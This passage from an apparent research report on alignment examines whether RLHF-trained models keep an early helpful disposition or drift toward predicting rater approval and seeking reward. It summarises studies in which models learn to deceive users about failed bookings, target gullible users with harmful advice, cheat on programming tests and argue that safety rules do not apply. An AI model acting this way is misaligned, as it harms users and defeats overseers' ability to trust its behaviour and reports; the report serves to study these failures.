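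BERT, a leading language model at the time, learned the shortcut anyway. After training on MNLI, it scored 84% on ordinary test pairs. On new pairs built to defeat the shortcut, it usually scored far below the 50% expected from guessing, and it got every pair wrong where the second sentence just swapped the subject and object. BERT probably had the necessary grammar, since another researcher had found that it handled subjects and verbs well, but the training data had done too little to make it use that grammar here.

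A conditional rule could account for many of the counterexamples. In 133 of the 261, the first sentence contained a negation that the second lacked, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could fit all of these by learning that such pairs contradict each other, and still use the shortcut elsewhere. McCoy and colleagues suggest this possibility but didn't test whether BERT had done it.

After training on an extra 30,000 pairs modelled on the test, equal to about 8% of the original training set, BERT learned to handle nearly all of the test's sentence types. But it sometimes learned too broad a rule. When the added pairs left out the passive sentences from which the second sentence did follow, BERT got all of those wrong, probably because the other passives in the added pairs had taught it that nothing follows from a passive sentence. A conditional rule learned from raters' mistakes could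 also be too broad, leading an assistant to leave out path warnings that its raters would have rewarded.

Larger models and longer training weaken the shortcut without any extra counterexamples. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, trained several models on MNLI for 20 passes through the data instead of the usual three or four. Their accuracy on McCoy and colleagues' whole test, half of which the shortcut gets right, was:

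| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| BERT without pretraining | 49.9% |
| BERT, small version, in earlier work with shorter training | 53.8% |
| BERT, small version | 62.5% |
| BERT, large version | 71.4% |
| RoBERTa, small version | 74.1% |
| RoBERTa, large version | 77.1% |

RoBERTa has the same design as BERT but learned from ten times as much text. Tu and colleagues counted 727 pairs in MNLI that resembled the difficult test pairs, or 0.2% of the data. When they removed the strongest counterexamples from training, most of the pretrained models fell to near chance, while removing the same number of random pairs did no harm. So pretraining helped the models learn more from a few counterexamples, but they still needed some.

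In this comparison, the shortcut corresponds to the goodness heuristic and grammar to approval prediction, because grammar also accounts for the counterexamples. The result is therefore encouraging for language inference, but it suggests that the heuristic is less likely to survive. Today's assistants are far larger than RoBERTa and learned from far more text, so they may need even fewer disagreement cases to find what those cases have in common.

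The change was also hard to see from ordinary scores. Accuracy on ordinary pairs stopped improving after about three passes, while accuracy on difficult pairs kept rising until about the tenth. A developer who stopped training when average accuracy levelled off would have left most of the shortcut in place, probably without knowing it existed.

Tu and colleagues also tested the same models on recognising paraphrases, where 247 counterexamples contradicted a similar shortcut. Pretraining made almost no difference on pairs built to defeat that shortcut. These pairs were longer and depended on subtler grammar, and the models struggled to reach 90% accuracy even with nearly 12,000 of them to learn from. The number of disagreements needed to displace a heuristic therefore depends on how hard the raters' mistakes are to describe. A model can easily learn that raters distrust path warnings, but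 it may need thousands of examples to learn that they miss flaws that depend on how two libraries interact.

### Targeting one user in fifty

The clearest example of rare bad feedback producing a conditional rule comes from an experiment by Williams and colleagues. A safety-trained model, Meta's small Llama-3-8B-Instruct, learned to target the 2% of simulated users who would reward harmful advice. The model counselled people about their problems, advised people who were considering something risky, tried to make bookings with a tool that always failed, and discussed politics.

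Another language model played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the assistant to make replies like those in the thumbs-up conversations more likely and replies like those in the thumbs-down conversations less likely, then repeated the cycle with new conversations. No starting situation came up twice, so the assistant couldn't gain anything by memorising exceptions.

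When every user rewarded bad behaviour, the assistant learned it within a few rounds. It told users that failed bookings had gone through, or tried to talk them out of the trip. It also left out the drawbacks of risky choices and agreed with extreme political opinions. Google's Gemma 2 models behaved the same way, including one more than three times as large as the Llama model.

In the 2% experiment, the researchers made most of the counselling users sensible. Each conversation began with notes about the user. The notes described exploitable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. After training, the assistant gave opposite advice to two users whose notes differed only in these traits.

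The assistant kept its initial safe habits with 98% of users. In further experiments, there were equal numbers of exploitable and sensible users. When the notes in the prompt differed only in whether the user liked red or blue, the assistant learned to target the red-lovers even faster than it had learned to target gullible users. This suggests that it learned to associate a cue with a reward more than it learned anything about gullible people.

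Targeting became less precise when the researchers gave both kinds of user identical opening messages, so that the assistant could tell them apart only from what they said later. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with exploitable users and 20% of conversations with other users. A conditional rule can therefore also apply to cases that resemble its targets. Some of the learned behaviour also spread to other tasks. A model that had learned to nudge people towards risky choices consistently lied about bookings when the researchers moved it to the booking task.

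Standard tests missed nearly all of this. On two benchmarks for sycophancy and one for toxic language, the model that targeted 2% of users scored the same as before training. Adding ordinary safety data, up to three quarters of the training total, did little to stop harmful counselling but improved some benchmark scores. General benchmarks rarely contain the cues that trigger a narrow rule, so a developer would have to look for such a rule in the conversations the model trained on.

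The 2% figure probably understates how much of the training favoured bad behaviour. The researchers trained on only the highest-rated and lowest-rated sixteenths of the conversations. If the exploitable users gave the highest ratings, they could have supplied almost a third of the positive examples (2% out of 6.25%). The users were also simulated, and the failing booking tool was deliberately unrealistic.

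The researchers point out that paid raters are harder to target because the model usually knows nothing about the person who will judge its answer. It can learn only mistakes that raters make on average. The request itself can still contain a cue, such as the file paths in the code-review example, and in that case the rule would apply to every user who asked about file paths.

*Conditional misalignment* (2026) found a similar pattern when researchers diluted bad training examples with good ones. Many of the resulting models behaved perfectly on standard tests but badly when a prompt contained cues from the bad examples. Further training on good data had the same result. The good data often removed bad behaviour in ordinary conversations and made it less common even when the cues were present.

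It can be hard to predict which cues will set off a rule. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports that models trained only on examples of appropriate behaviour carried what they had learned into contexts where it was harmful, because their internal representations of those contexts were similar to those of the training contexts. An assistant that had learned to leave out path warnings might likewise leave out warnings about web addresses, which also contain slashes and folder names.

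### From a patchwork of rules to a general motive

A model could in principle collect conditional rules until they covered every mistake its raters make. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) calls such a collection an "optimal kludge", a patchwork of motives that together earn the highest possible reward.

In their model, an AI's decisions are the product of many cognitive patterns, computations that push it towards particular actions. A pattern gains influence when the actions it causes lead training to strengthen it. Since training scores only behaviour, any set of motives that produces the best-scoring behaviour does equally well. That set can be reward-seeking, scheming, or a kludge of motives that may each matter only in certain contexts. A coding assistant might want to pass tests when there are tests, and to sound confident when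 a reward model is scoring its prose.

The main argument against kludges is that they do badly in new situations. When training introduces a task for which the AI has no suitable habit, but the AI can work out what would score well, acting on the general motive earns the reward, so training strengthens that motive and not the narrow habits. *Physics of RL* (2026) formalises this argument for reinforcement learning across varied tasks, where every task strengthens a general motive such as reward-seeking, provided that what the AI learns in one task carries over to the others.

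Mallen and Shlegeris also say that a kludge could be enough if developers calculate reward in only a handful of ways, perhaps with one fixed reward model and a few kinds of test, because an AI could then manage with one motive for each. The description-length example has the same trade-off, with 20 blind spots favouring conditional rules and 100 favouring approval prediction. This suggests that developers who make training more varied without closing the gaps in their grading could unintentionally favour a general motive to score well.

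Because grading has flaws, the motives that developers intend usually score slightly below the maximum. A small kludge could make up the difference without replacing those motives. The AI would still mostly try to help, with a few added habits for cases where helping isn't rewarded. This matches the conditional-rule outcome, and the goodness heuristic would keep most of its influence.

Something like it may already exist. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026) describes an AI that largely wants to help but whose drive to score well makes its safety work sloppy, and calls this "somewhat similar to the current situation". This comparison is a judgement about current models, not a measurement. The drive also sounds more general than a handful of habits, so good motives may be able to coexist with some general reward-seeking too.

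Mallen and Shlegeris don't expect training to reach the best-scoring behaviour. They think many current models finish reinforcement learning without trying tricks that would have earned more reward, and so stay closer to what they learned in pretraining. They acknowledge that their model would predict little if motives depended heavily on the order of training. They consider this kind of dependence somewhat plausible and, like Cotra, give the example of an AI that gets caught trying a trick early on and never tries it again. The incumbency argument also depends on training order having this effect, which researchers can test by changing what a model learns first.

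## Experiments on whether what is learned first lasts

If the incumbency argument is right, a goodness heuristic that forms first still determines a model's answers when training ends. Researchers can test this on real networks by choosing what a network learns first and then rewarding something else. The later training might leave the early behaviour intact, erase it, or build something that overrides it while it remains in the network. A network can give the same answers whether the early behaviour was erased or overridden, but if it was only overridden, a little further training may be enough to restore it.

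### Strong models trained on a weaker model's labels

The best-known experiment of this kind is OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023). To study what happens when people supervise models more capable than themselves, the researchers used a weak model in place of the people. They trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, some of which it got wrong. They then fine-tuned a larger pretrained model, the student, on all of those labels. The largest student was GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, and the models differed in pretraining compute by up to a factor of about ten million.

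They measured how much of the performance gap each student recovered:

share recovered = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling − supervisor's accuracy)

The ceiling is the accuracy the same student reaches when it trains on correct labels. For example, a student that scores 75% has recovered half the gap between a supervisor's 60% and a ceiling of 90%.

Students almost always did better than their supervisors, a result called "weak-to-strong generalization." On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap. On the preference data behind ChatGPT's reward models, the task closest to RLHF, students usually recovered only about 10%.

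When student and supervisor were close in ability, the student's true accuracy typically rose throughout training. When they were far apart, it often rose and then fell before the student had finished one pass through the data. Stopping at the best point would have recovered about 5 percentage points more of the gap on reward modelling and 15 more on the language tasks. For the 30-point gap in the example, that would be 1.5 and 4.5 points of accuracy.

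The researchers could find the best point to stop training only by looking at the correct answers. On the language tasks, stopping according to the weak labels left the students about 10 points below their best performance. Developers with flawed held-out ratings would have the same problem.

A student sees each example only once during the first epoch, so it must have learned a general pattern in its supervisor's errors rather than memorised individual ones. But the students nearly always ended up performing better than their supervisors, so they adopted the supervisor's errors in some cases and kept their own better answers in most.

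### Why larger students copied fewer errors

Burns and colleagues also found that larger students copied their supervisor's mistakes less often than smaller students did, even without early stopping. This is compatible with the rise and fall in accuracy, because one result follows a single student through training and the other compares different students. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a supervisor answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 700 right:

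| Student | Correct where the supervisor is right (of 700) | Supervisor's mistakes copied (of 300) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, end of training | 670 | 240 | 73% |
| Large, best point | 690 | 90 | 90% |
| Large, end of training | 695 | 135 | 86% |

The large student gets worse after its best point because it picks up 45 more of the supervisor's mistakes. It still ends with far fewer of them than the small student.

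Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have difficulty fitting the errors of the smaller models supervising them, at least when fine-tuning data are limited. In their tests with artificial supervisor errors, the pretrained models did better when the errors were harder to imitate. These results fit the earlier calculation, in which an inaccurate prediction of approval never displaced the goodness heuristic.

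With unlimited data, they expect all of this protection to disappear. A student trained only to match the weak labels should eventually imitate its supervisor perfectly and recover none of the gap. The overtaking-time formula implies the same for predictable mistakes.

A weak model's mistakes resemble a human rater's in that they depend on the case and come from not understanding it. But the student's training data probably included very little about how small language models misjudge questions, and a great deal about how people do. Burns and colleagues list this among the main weaknesses of their experiment, since human errors may be easier for a future model to imitate. The experiment was harsher than ordinary rating in that the weakest supervisors were wrong far more than 1% of the time. But on the language tasks, the labels also showed how confident the supervisor was, which a rater's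 choice between two answers doesn't reveal.

### What theory proves about the early phase

*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) reproduced the rise and fall in a network small enough to analyse. The data are like pictures cut into patches, where some patches carry an easy signal, some carry a hard one, and the rest are background noise. In a picture of a dog, the face might be the easy signal and the tail the hard one. The supervisor is a linear model that can learn faces but not tails, so it can only guess when a picture shows a tail and no face. The student is a two-layer network that could in principle get every picture right.

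Many pictures show both the face and the tail. The supervisor labels these correctly from the face, and the student learns from them what a tail looks like, so it can then recognise a dog from the tail alone.

How long this lasts depends on the amount of data. Oh and colleagues proved that if pictures are plentiful, the student at some early point in training gives the true label for every training picture, including those the supervisor mislabelled, and makes almost no mistakes on new pictures. They didn't prove what happens afterwards, but in their experiments, accuracy on new pictures often fell and then levelled off near the supervisor's accuracy or below it.

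Their intuition is that the fall comes from the same imbalance as in the two-feature model. The mislabelled pictures that show only a tail come to have the most influence on training, and they begin to undo what the student knew about tails. If this is right, the late phase erases part of the early knowledge as well as overriding it.

With scarce data, the student fits the labels mainly by memorising each picture's background, and the proof does cover the end of training in this case. Above a certain number of pictures, the student is more accurate than its supervisor even though it has memorised every wrong label. Below a similar number, it still makes errors at a rate comparable to the supervisor's. In simulations with a supervisor that was 85% accurate, the student ended up more accurate than the supervisor with 2,000 pictures but not with 75. With 20,000, it reached near-perfect accuracy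 early and then declined.

In a long training run, more data can do more damage to what the student learned first. With 2,000 pictures, the student memorised the wrong labels as exceptions, but with 20,000 they changed its general rule. An assistant that constantly gets new requests is more like the 20,000-picture case.

The researchers found a similar but much weaker pattern with handwritten digits. The student's lead over its supervisor was 2.4 percentage points with 1,000 training images and 0.7 points with 2,500. Each figure is an average of only five runs, whose accuracies varied by a few points, so this is weak evidence that the lead shrinks with more training images.

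The supervisor in this model is like a rater who doesn't know about a certain kind of flaw. But the supervisor is right about half the time on the pictures it can't understand, whereas raters who don't recognise the "/safedir" flaw may prefer the friendly review nearly every time. Their labels would then contradict the student's knowledge from the start.

Oh and colleagues start their student from random weights. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) instead analyses a student that has already learned the hard part of a task in pretraining. The student then learns the easy part from a weak teacher and retains the hard part. The analysis covers only one gradient step on the network's first layer, so it can't show whether thousands more steps would erase what the student learned in pretraining.

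In a separate linear model, they found that a penalty on large weights can help a student surpass its teacher, but only if the teacher's own penalty was too weak and the teacher had fitted noise. In the two-feature model, weight decay, which also penalizes large weights, made approval overtake goodness sooner. Such penalties may therefore help against errors that look like noise but not protect a heuristic from a rater's consistent blind spots.

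### Learning the pattern before the errors

Work on noisy labels shows the same order of learning when the errors are random. Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, randomly changed 40% of the labels in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Their network first predicted the true labels, even for many of the mislabelled photographs, and later memorised the wrong ones.

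They proved that this can happen even in a linear classifier. The correctly labelled majority determines what the classifier learns at first. As in the two-feature model, the majority's influence shrinks once the classifier has learned the true pattern. The wrong labels then dominate training, and the classifier eventually fits all of them.

The proof requires almost as many input features as examples, which lets the classifier memorise the mislabelled examples using features that have little to do with the true pattern. These features outweigh the pattern on those examples, so the classifier can fit the wrong labels without unlearning the pattern. Because the wrong labels were random, the experiment is good evidence that clean patterns are learned first but weak evidence on whether they survive systematic labelling mistakes.

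Liu and colleagues also made the early learning last by adding a term to the loss that rewards the network for agreeing with its own earlier predictions, which were mostly right before memorisation began. The term keeps correctly labelled examples influential and cancels much of the effect of wrong labels. With it, the network didn't memorise the wrong labels and kept improving on the correctly labelled examples.

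Burns and colleagues used a related method, rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers even where they contradicted the weak labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the median share of the gap recovered on language tasks rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. Where the student was much more capable than its supervisor, the gain from stopping training at the best point also shrank from about 15 percentage points to about 5, which means the student lost much less performance late in training.

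Both methods protect whatever the model learns first, so they would preserve an early habit of flattery just as well as an early goodness heuristic. Their large effect also suggests that ordinary training can overwrite early knowledge fairly easily.

### Early features that stay in the network

A researcher can't tell from a network's answers alone whether an early habit is gone or still present but overridden. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, therefore looked inside small networks they had trained to label strings of +1s and −1s. A simple feature of the strings matched the label in a fraction λ of cases, and a more complex one matched it every time. The networks usually learned the simple feature first.

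The researchers call the simple feature "spurious" because a developer in their setting would want to remove it. In this report, the simple feature corresponds to the goodness heuristic, which is learned early and fits most of the ratings, and the complex feature corresponds to approval prediction. The disagreement rate ε is 1 − λ.

They showed that once a network has made the best use of the simple feature, the gradient towards the complex one is 4λ(1 − λ) times what it would otherwise be. At λ = 0.99 this factor is about 0.04, the same 25-fold reduction as in the two-feature model. Unlike the two-feature model, which received the complex feature as an input, these networks had to build it from scratch.

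Even with λ as high as 0.99, the networks eventually learned the complex feature perfectly, although it took them much longer. This counts against the claim that a 1% disagreement rate can never displace an early heuristic, at least when the disagreements are fully predictable and fresh data keep arriving.

But the simple feature didn't disappear. The networks had split into two largely separate groups of neurons, one for each feature. When λ was high, so that the simple feature fit nearly all the data, its group kept its weights long after the complex feature outweighed it in the network's output, even when the researchers penalised large weights. When λ was only about 0.6, the simple feature fit the data poorly and gradually faded.

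If a goodness heuristic behaved like this, developers might restore it with little compute. Qiu and colleagues retrained only the last layer of their networks on data in which the simple feature no longer predicted the label, and the networks relied on that feature less. Developers could try to strengthen a goodness heuristic by retraining the last layer on cases where better judges had corrected the raters' mistakes. They would still need those judges, and a language model's tendencies to pursue goodness and approval may not be as separate as the features in those networks.

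Reinforcement learning can also leave early values in place. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents in mazes to reach objects such as a red cross or a black ring. They then trained most of the agents on a different goal. Finally, they put pairs of objects in new mazes and recorded which object each of 108 agents went to.

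The agents still valued features of their first goal after the second stage, even when the second goal didn't share them. Reversing the order of the two stages could change an agent's final preferences considerably. When the goals shared a feature, the agents learned less about what was new. For example, an agent trained on red crosses and then black crosses would value crosses strongly, but would value blackness much less than if the two goals had shared nothing. Brown and Young connect this weaker learning with gradient starvation. It is the clearest support in these experiments for the idea that an early tendency holds back later ones if it keeps earning reward.

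However, a program gave the rewards and made no mistakes, and in these runs the second stage never penalised an agent for its first goal. The early values survived later training that ignored them, which is a weaker test than surviving a rater who repeatedly marks them down.

### Habits from pretraining

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that fine-tuned language models tend to revert to the behavior they learned first, during pretraining. They call this elasticity.

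In one experiment, researchers saved copies of a model at several points during fine-tuning. They then trained later copies on the answers of earlier ones, and earlier copies on the answers of later ones. Training later copies on earlier copies' answers gave a lower training loss in every comparison, across three models and three datasets. The differences ranged from 0.0002 to almost 0.1, so some were negligible.

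In another experiment, they fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe conversation and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe examples. Models that had seen more safe examples behaved better at first but lost their good behaviour faster once the unsafe training began. After the initial drop, the decline slowed. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

Whether this helps the incumbency argument depends on where the goodness heuristic comes from. If it comes from pretraining, it may be hard to train away. If it forms early in RLHF, as in the code-reviewer example, it belongs to the part of training that was easiest to undo. The unsafe examples resemble an attack more than human rating, because all of them opposed the safe behaviour and none came from a rater's honest mistake.

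The theory behind elasticity also concerns the amount of data more than its order. Ji and colleagues treat a model as compressing all of its training data together, and derive that a small new dataset disturbs the model's fit to each older dataset in inverse proportion to the older dataset's size. In this account, the effects of pretraining last because it uses so much data, and an early heuristic supported by only a few thousand ratings would get no benefit from being learned first.

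In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested how well early dispositions survive. They pretrained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, changing only what the models read about AI. Some models read extra synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behave well in high-stakes situations. Others read documents in which AI systems behave badly. All the models then went through the same post-training, on 2.15 million example conversations and about 270,000 preference pairs. The researchers asked the models what they would do in thousands of scenarios, each with one good option and one tempting bad one.

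| What the model read about AI | Bad choices before post-training | Bad choices after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 34% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 28% |
| Extra documents on good behaviour, throughout | 9% | 9% |
| Extra documents on good behaviour, only at the end | 1% | 9% |
| Extra documents on bad behaviour, throughout | 51% | 21% |
| Extra documents on bad behaviour, only at the end | 74% | 43% |

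Most of the advantage from reading about good behaviour survived post-training. Models that had read about it throughout made 36 percentage points fewer bad choices than ordinary models before post-training, and 25 points fewer afterwards. The figures after post-training come from models instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless. The documents covered the same scenarios as these questions, but a second set of questions without matching documents gave similar results.

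Models that saw bad documents throughout pretraining lost the bad disposition and ended up making fewer bad choices than ordinary models, possibly because a model with a clearer idea of bad behaviour is easier to train out of it. More of the documents' effect remained when they came only at the end of pretraining. We would expect the opposite if dispositions lasted because they were learned first.

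Post-training did little to oppose the good disposition. Its safety examples dealt mostly with toxic content and dangerous requests, while the scenarios were about things like deception and seeking power. Tice and colleagues also left out reinforcement learning and trained only one model of each kind. Their result shows that an early disposition can survive a lot of later training on other things, but not what happens when raters reward the opposite.

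### When later reward opposes an early disposition

In newer experiments, the later training does reward the opposite of what was learned first. In *Alignment by Socialization* (2026), small networks first learned rules of conduct from people and then trained in a setting that rewarded only finishing the task. Their probability of breaking a rule passed 0.99 within five encounters with each situation at every learning rate tested, and at the highest rate it rose from below 0.007 to 0.999. When the networks also kept retraining on all their earlier data, the probability stayed at or below 0.0001.

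The earlier behaviour stayed intact when the old data was replayed during later training, and vanished almost at once when it wasn't. RLHF falls between these two cases. At a disagreement rate of 1%, the other 99% of ratings still reward goodness, much as the replayed data kept reinforcing the earlier behaviour. But those ratings reward predicting approval equally well, so they protect the heuristic less than replay protected the rules of conduct.

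Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, ran a more realistic test on gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI that reasons in writing before it answers. They first gave it a character based on a short constitution, with rules such as avoiding harm, being honest and never gaming an evaluation. To do this, they trained it on documents about the rules, then on example answers, and then with reinforcement learning, in which an AI judge checked whether its answers followed the constitution. After that, they used reinforcement learning to reward it for breaking the rules.

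In one version, the model earned reward for answering harmful requests if they were rewritten as mathematics problems, but not if they were worded normally. The original model's rate of harmful answers to rewritten requests rose from 8% to 82% in 60 training steps. The models with the trained character reached 60% after 60 steps and had nearly caught up after 120. When the researchers kept rewarding adherence to the constitution on some of the other prompts, the rate after 120 steps was 65%.

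The early character therefore slowed the change but didn't prevent it, as the cautious version of the incumbency argument predicts. The rule against harm may not have been the reason, because a model trained on a constitution without that rule resisted about as well. Something else about the character training, perhaps just the extra training, made the models slower to change.

The models' reasoning suggests that later training overrode the rule without erasing it. In 92% of their harmful answers, the models with the trained character argued that their rules didn't cover the request, for example because a sharpened improvised blade was only a small weapon. The original model argued this way in 34% of its harmful answers. A model that had lost the rule entirely would have had no reason to argue that it didn't apply. But showing the models the constitution again didn't bring their refusals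 close to the original level, so an overridden rule can be hard to restore.

In the other version, the models trained on programming tasks that they could pass by cheating. On new tasks that were impossible to pass honestly, the original model's cheating rate rose from 3% to 38%, and the models with the trained character learned to cheat too. But these models still cheated less than the original on written tasks unlike the programming ones. Likewise, after the training on harmful requests, their rate of lying on a separate honesty test barely rose compared with the original model's. The early character weakened where reward opposed it and partly survived elsewhere, much as the assistant trained on exploitable users kept its safe habits with everyone else.

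The grading errors in these experiments were much easier to learn than most human errors. The mathematical wording was an obvious cue, and the judge consistently rewarded harmful answers that used it. Human raters make mistakes less often, and their mistakes seldom come with such a clear cue. The programming tasks are closer to real training, where developers sometimes accidentally leave gaps in their tests.

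Khursheed and colleagues also review recent studies with mixed results. Kutasov and colleagues found that the effects of training on a constitution lasted through reinforcement learning for harmlessness, and Schoen and colleagues found that the effects of training against scheming weakened only slightly under further training for capabilities. Neither kind of later training was designed to reward the opposite behaviour. But Korbak and colleagues found that some effects of early alignment training washed out during ordinary training for capabilities. Baines and colleagues tested the case most like rare disagreement between approval and goodness. They mixed a small fraction of conflicting examples into later fine-tuning, which erased the effects of the earlier training.

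## When predicting approval becomes cheap

Many of the networks in those experiments had to learn from scratch whatever the later training rewarded, but a large language model may already have learned a great deal about the people who will rate it before RLHF begins. The second reply to the incumbency argument is that such a model needs little further training to predict approval, so even the weak pressure from rare disagreements may be enough to make it start using those predictions.

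### Knowing about raters and acting on it

Before a model can choose answers by predicting approval, it has to learn what its raters believe and where they go wrong, and training has to connect that knowledge to its choice of answer. An assistant might be able to explain why a busy reviewer would dismiss the "/safedir" warning and still write the warning, because nothing in its network connects what it knows about reviewers to the reviews it writes.

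RLHF may not have to teach a model to predict approval from scratch. Pretraining teaches much of this skill, as Cotra pointed out, and other training can add to it. For example, a model that practises grading other models' answers learns to predict ratings directly. A developer who tracks only how often approval and goodness disagree would miss this improvement, because the ratings stay the same while the model gets better at predicting them.

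A model can represent a feature long before it tends to use it. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) fine-tuned RoBERTa, one of the models from the shortcut experiments, on sentences that a grammatical rule and a surface pattern classified equally well. RoBERTa represented the grammatical features early in pretraining, but it needed far more pretraining data before it relied on them over surface patterns. So a model that represents information about raters won't necessarily act on it. But today's assistants have had much more pretraining than RoBERTa, and the result suggests that more pretraining can make a model more likely to use what it represents.

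### How readability changes the speed

The two-feature model received a perfect prediction, a, of its raters' approval. Suppose we multiply that prediction by a strength s between 0 and 1, so that the model's input is s·a instead of a. A low s represents a prediction that exists somewhere in the network but barely reaches the parts that choose the answer.

What affects the answers is now the contribution c = s·w_a. A faint input slows its growth twice. Training pushes a weight in proportion to the size of its input, so w_a at first grows at s × 2ε(1 − ε). Each unit of weight then adds only s to the contribution, which gives

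c′ = s² × 2ε(1 − ε)

If s rises from 0.1 to 1, the contribution starts growing a hundred times as fast, with no change in the ratings. For a disagreement rate of 1%, and a model that has already fitted the ratings with goodness alone:

| Strength s | Initial growth of approval's contribution | Time until approval overtakes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0198 | 279 |
| 0.1 | 0.000198 | about 16,500 |
| 0.01 | 0.00000198 | about 1.6 million |

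(The first tenfold drop in s lengthens the time by a factor of about 60 and not 100, because a slower change gives the weight on goodness time to fall further, so approval has less far to climb.)

Readability can therefore matter more than the quality of the ratings. Suppose a developer cuts the raters' error rate from 1% to 0.1%, while other training raises s from 0.1 to 1. The overtaking time falls from about 16,500 units to 3,950, so the heuristic is displaced sooner despite the better ratings.

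The strength of the approval prediction, s, can also determine whether approval ever overtakes goodness. At full strength (s = 1), weight decay made approval overtake sooner. But a weak prediction needs a large weight to have much effect, and weight decay shrinks large weights the most. With a decay of 0.001 and a disagreement rate of 1%, goodness stays ahead however long training lasts if s is below about 0.44. At s = 0.1, the model ends up with a 2% chance of giving the answer that raters wrongly prefer, compared with 89% at s = 1.

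This calculation holds s fixed, which favors the goodness heuristic. In a real network, gradients also reach the earlier layers that produce the approval prediction. Cases where approval and goodness disagree can therefore make the prediction easier for later layers to read, as well as increase the weight on it, so the shift toward relying on it could speed up during training.

### How many counterexamples it takes

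Experiments on language models support the idea that readability and contrary evidence can substitute for each other. In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) trained networks on data in which one feature always predicted the label and a second usually did. They varied the share of counterexamples, the training examples in which the second feature gave the wrong answer. The first feature corresponds to predicted approval, the second to goodness, and the counterexamples to cases where approval and goodness disagree.

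They measured how easily a model could extract each feature by training a classifier to detect it and counting the bits needed to transmit the correct labels as the classifier learned. An easy feature takes few bits because the classifier soon learns to predict the labels.

In one test, a small network classified sequences of ten numbers. The unreliable feature was whether the sequence contained a 2. When the reliable feature was whether it contained a 1, which is about as easy to detect, the network made no errors after training on 200,000 sequences, only 0.1% of which were counterexamples. When the reliable feature was whether the first and last numbers matched, the network kept making errors even when a large share of the training sequences were counterexamples.

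Lovering and colleagues then fine-tuned pretrained models to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, using 20 pairs of features. For example, subject-verb agreement might be the reliable feature in a pair and sentence length the unreliable one. The easier the reliable feature was to extract relative to the other, the fewer counterexamples a model needed before it used the reliable one. The rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2, where −1 would be a perfect inverse ranking. When the reliable feature was the easier one, models tended to use it without any counterexamples. If raters' approval were easier for a model to extract than the quality of its own answers, the model might therefore learn to predict approval even from raters who never made mistakes.

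The study didn't establish that extractability caused the difference, because it compared different features without varying how easily a given model could extract the same one. Both features were also available from the start of fine-tuning, so the models weren't already relying on one when the other became available.

In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) found the same pattern with reinforcement learning and a learned reward. They trained GPT-2 to continue film reviews in a positive tone if the prompt had a certain feature and in a negative tone otherwise. In one version, the feature was a rating above 6 out of 10, and the misleading feature was the word "review" before the rating. GPT-2 handled counterexamples well only once they made up 5% of its training prompts. The share needed was 1%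 for an easier feature and 50% for a harder one.

A 1% disagreement rate could therefore be plenty or far too little. Even when GPT-2 learned to handle the counterexamples, it didn't always learn the intended feature. Its results were mixed on prompts that contained only that feature, and Cruz and colleagues suggest that it may have learned a separate response to each type of prompt. That looks more like a set of conditional rules than a general change of strategy.

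### One skill for many tasks

These experiments each involved a single task, but developers train assistants on many. *Physics of RL* formalises the argument that varied tasks favour a general motive, using a mathematical model to show how reward-seeking might become dominant from a very small start. Its author also worked on the 2025 anti-scheming paper from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour.

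The model divides an AI's attempts at a task into those where it reasons about reward and those where it doesn't. Its average reward is

R = p·r + (1 − p)·l

Here p is the AI's propensity to reason about reward, r is its average reward when it does (its reward-seeking skill) and l is its average reward when it doesn't (its local skill). The skill gap is r − l. Training raises p when the gap is positive, much as in replicator dynamics. Training also improves each skill in proportion to how often the AI uses it, at a rate called the skill's learnability.

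On a single task, a low starting propensity for reward-seeking is a serious handicap, because the local skill gets nearly all the practice. Reward-seeking can still win if it starts at a higher skill level and the local skill improves too slowly to catch up, or if it starts behind the local skill but improves quickly enough with practice to overtake it.

Adding tasks changes this if what the AI learns about graders on one task helps on the others. Suppose it makes 1,000 attempts at each task and reasons about reward in 1% of them. On each task, it practices that task's local skill 990 times and reward-seeking 10 times. If reward-seeking transfers perfectly and local skills don't transfer at all, then after 99 tasks the AI has practiced reward-seeking 990 times, as much as each local skill. If it reasons about reward in only 0.1% of attempts, this takes 999 tasks.

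The simulations in *Physics of RL* show a similar relationship. Reward-seeking dominates by the end of training if the number of tasks exceeds a threshold. That threshold is higher when reward-seeking is rarer at the start, and the relationship is close to a straight line on a log-log plot. So if developers keep making training more diverse, a low starting propensity delays reward-seeking but doesn't rule it out. Knowing how file paths work helps a code reviewer with a few reviews, but asking "what will they check?" could also help with essays and spreadsheets.

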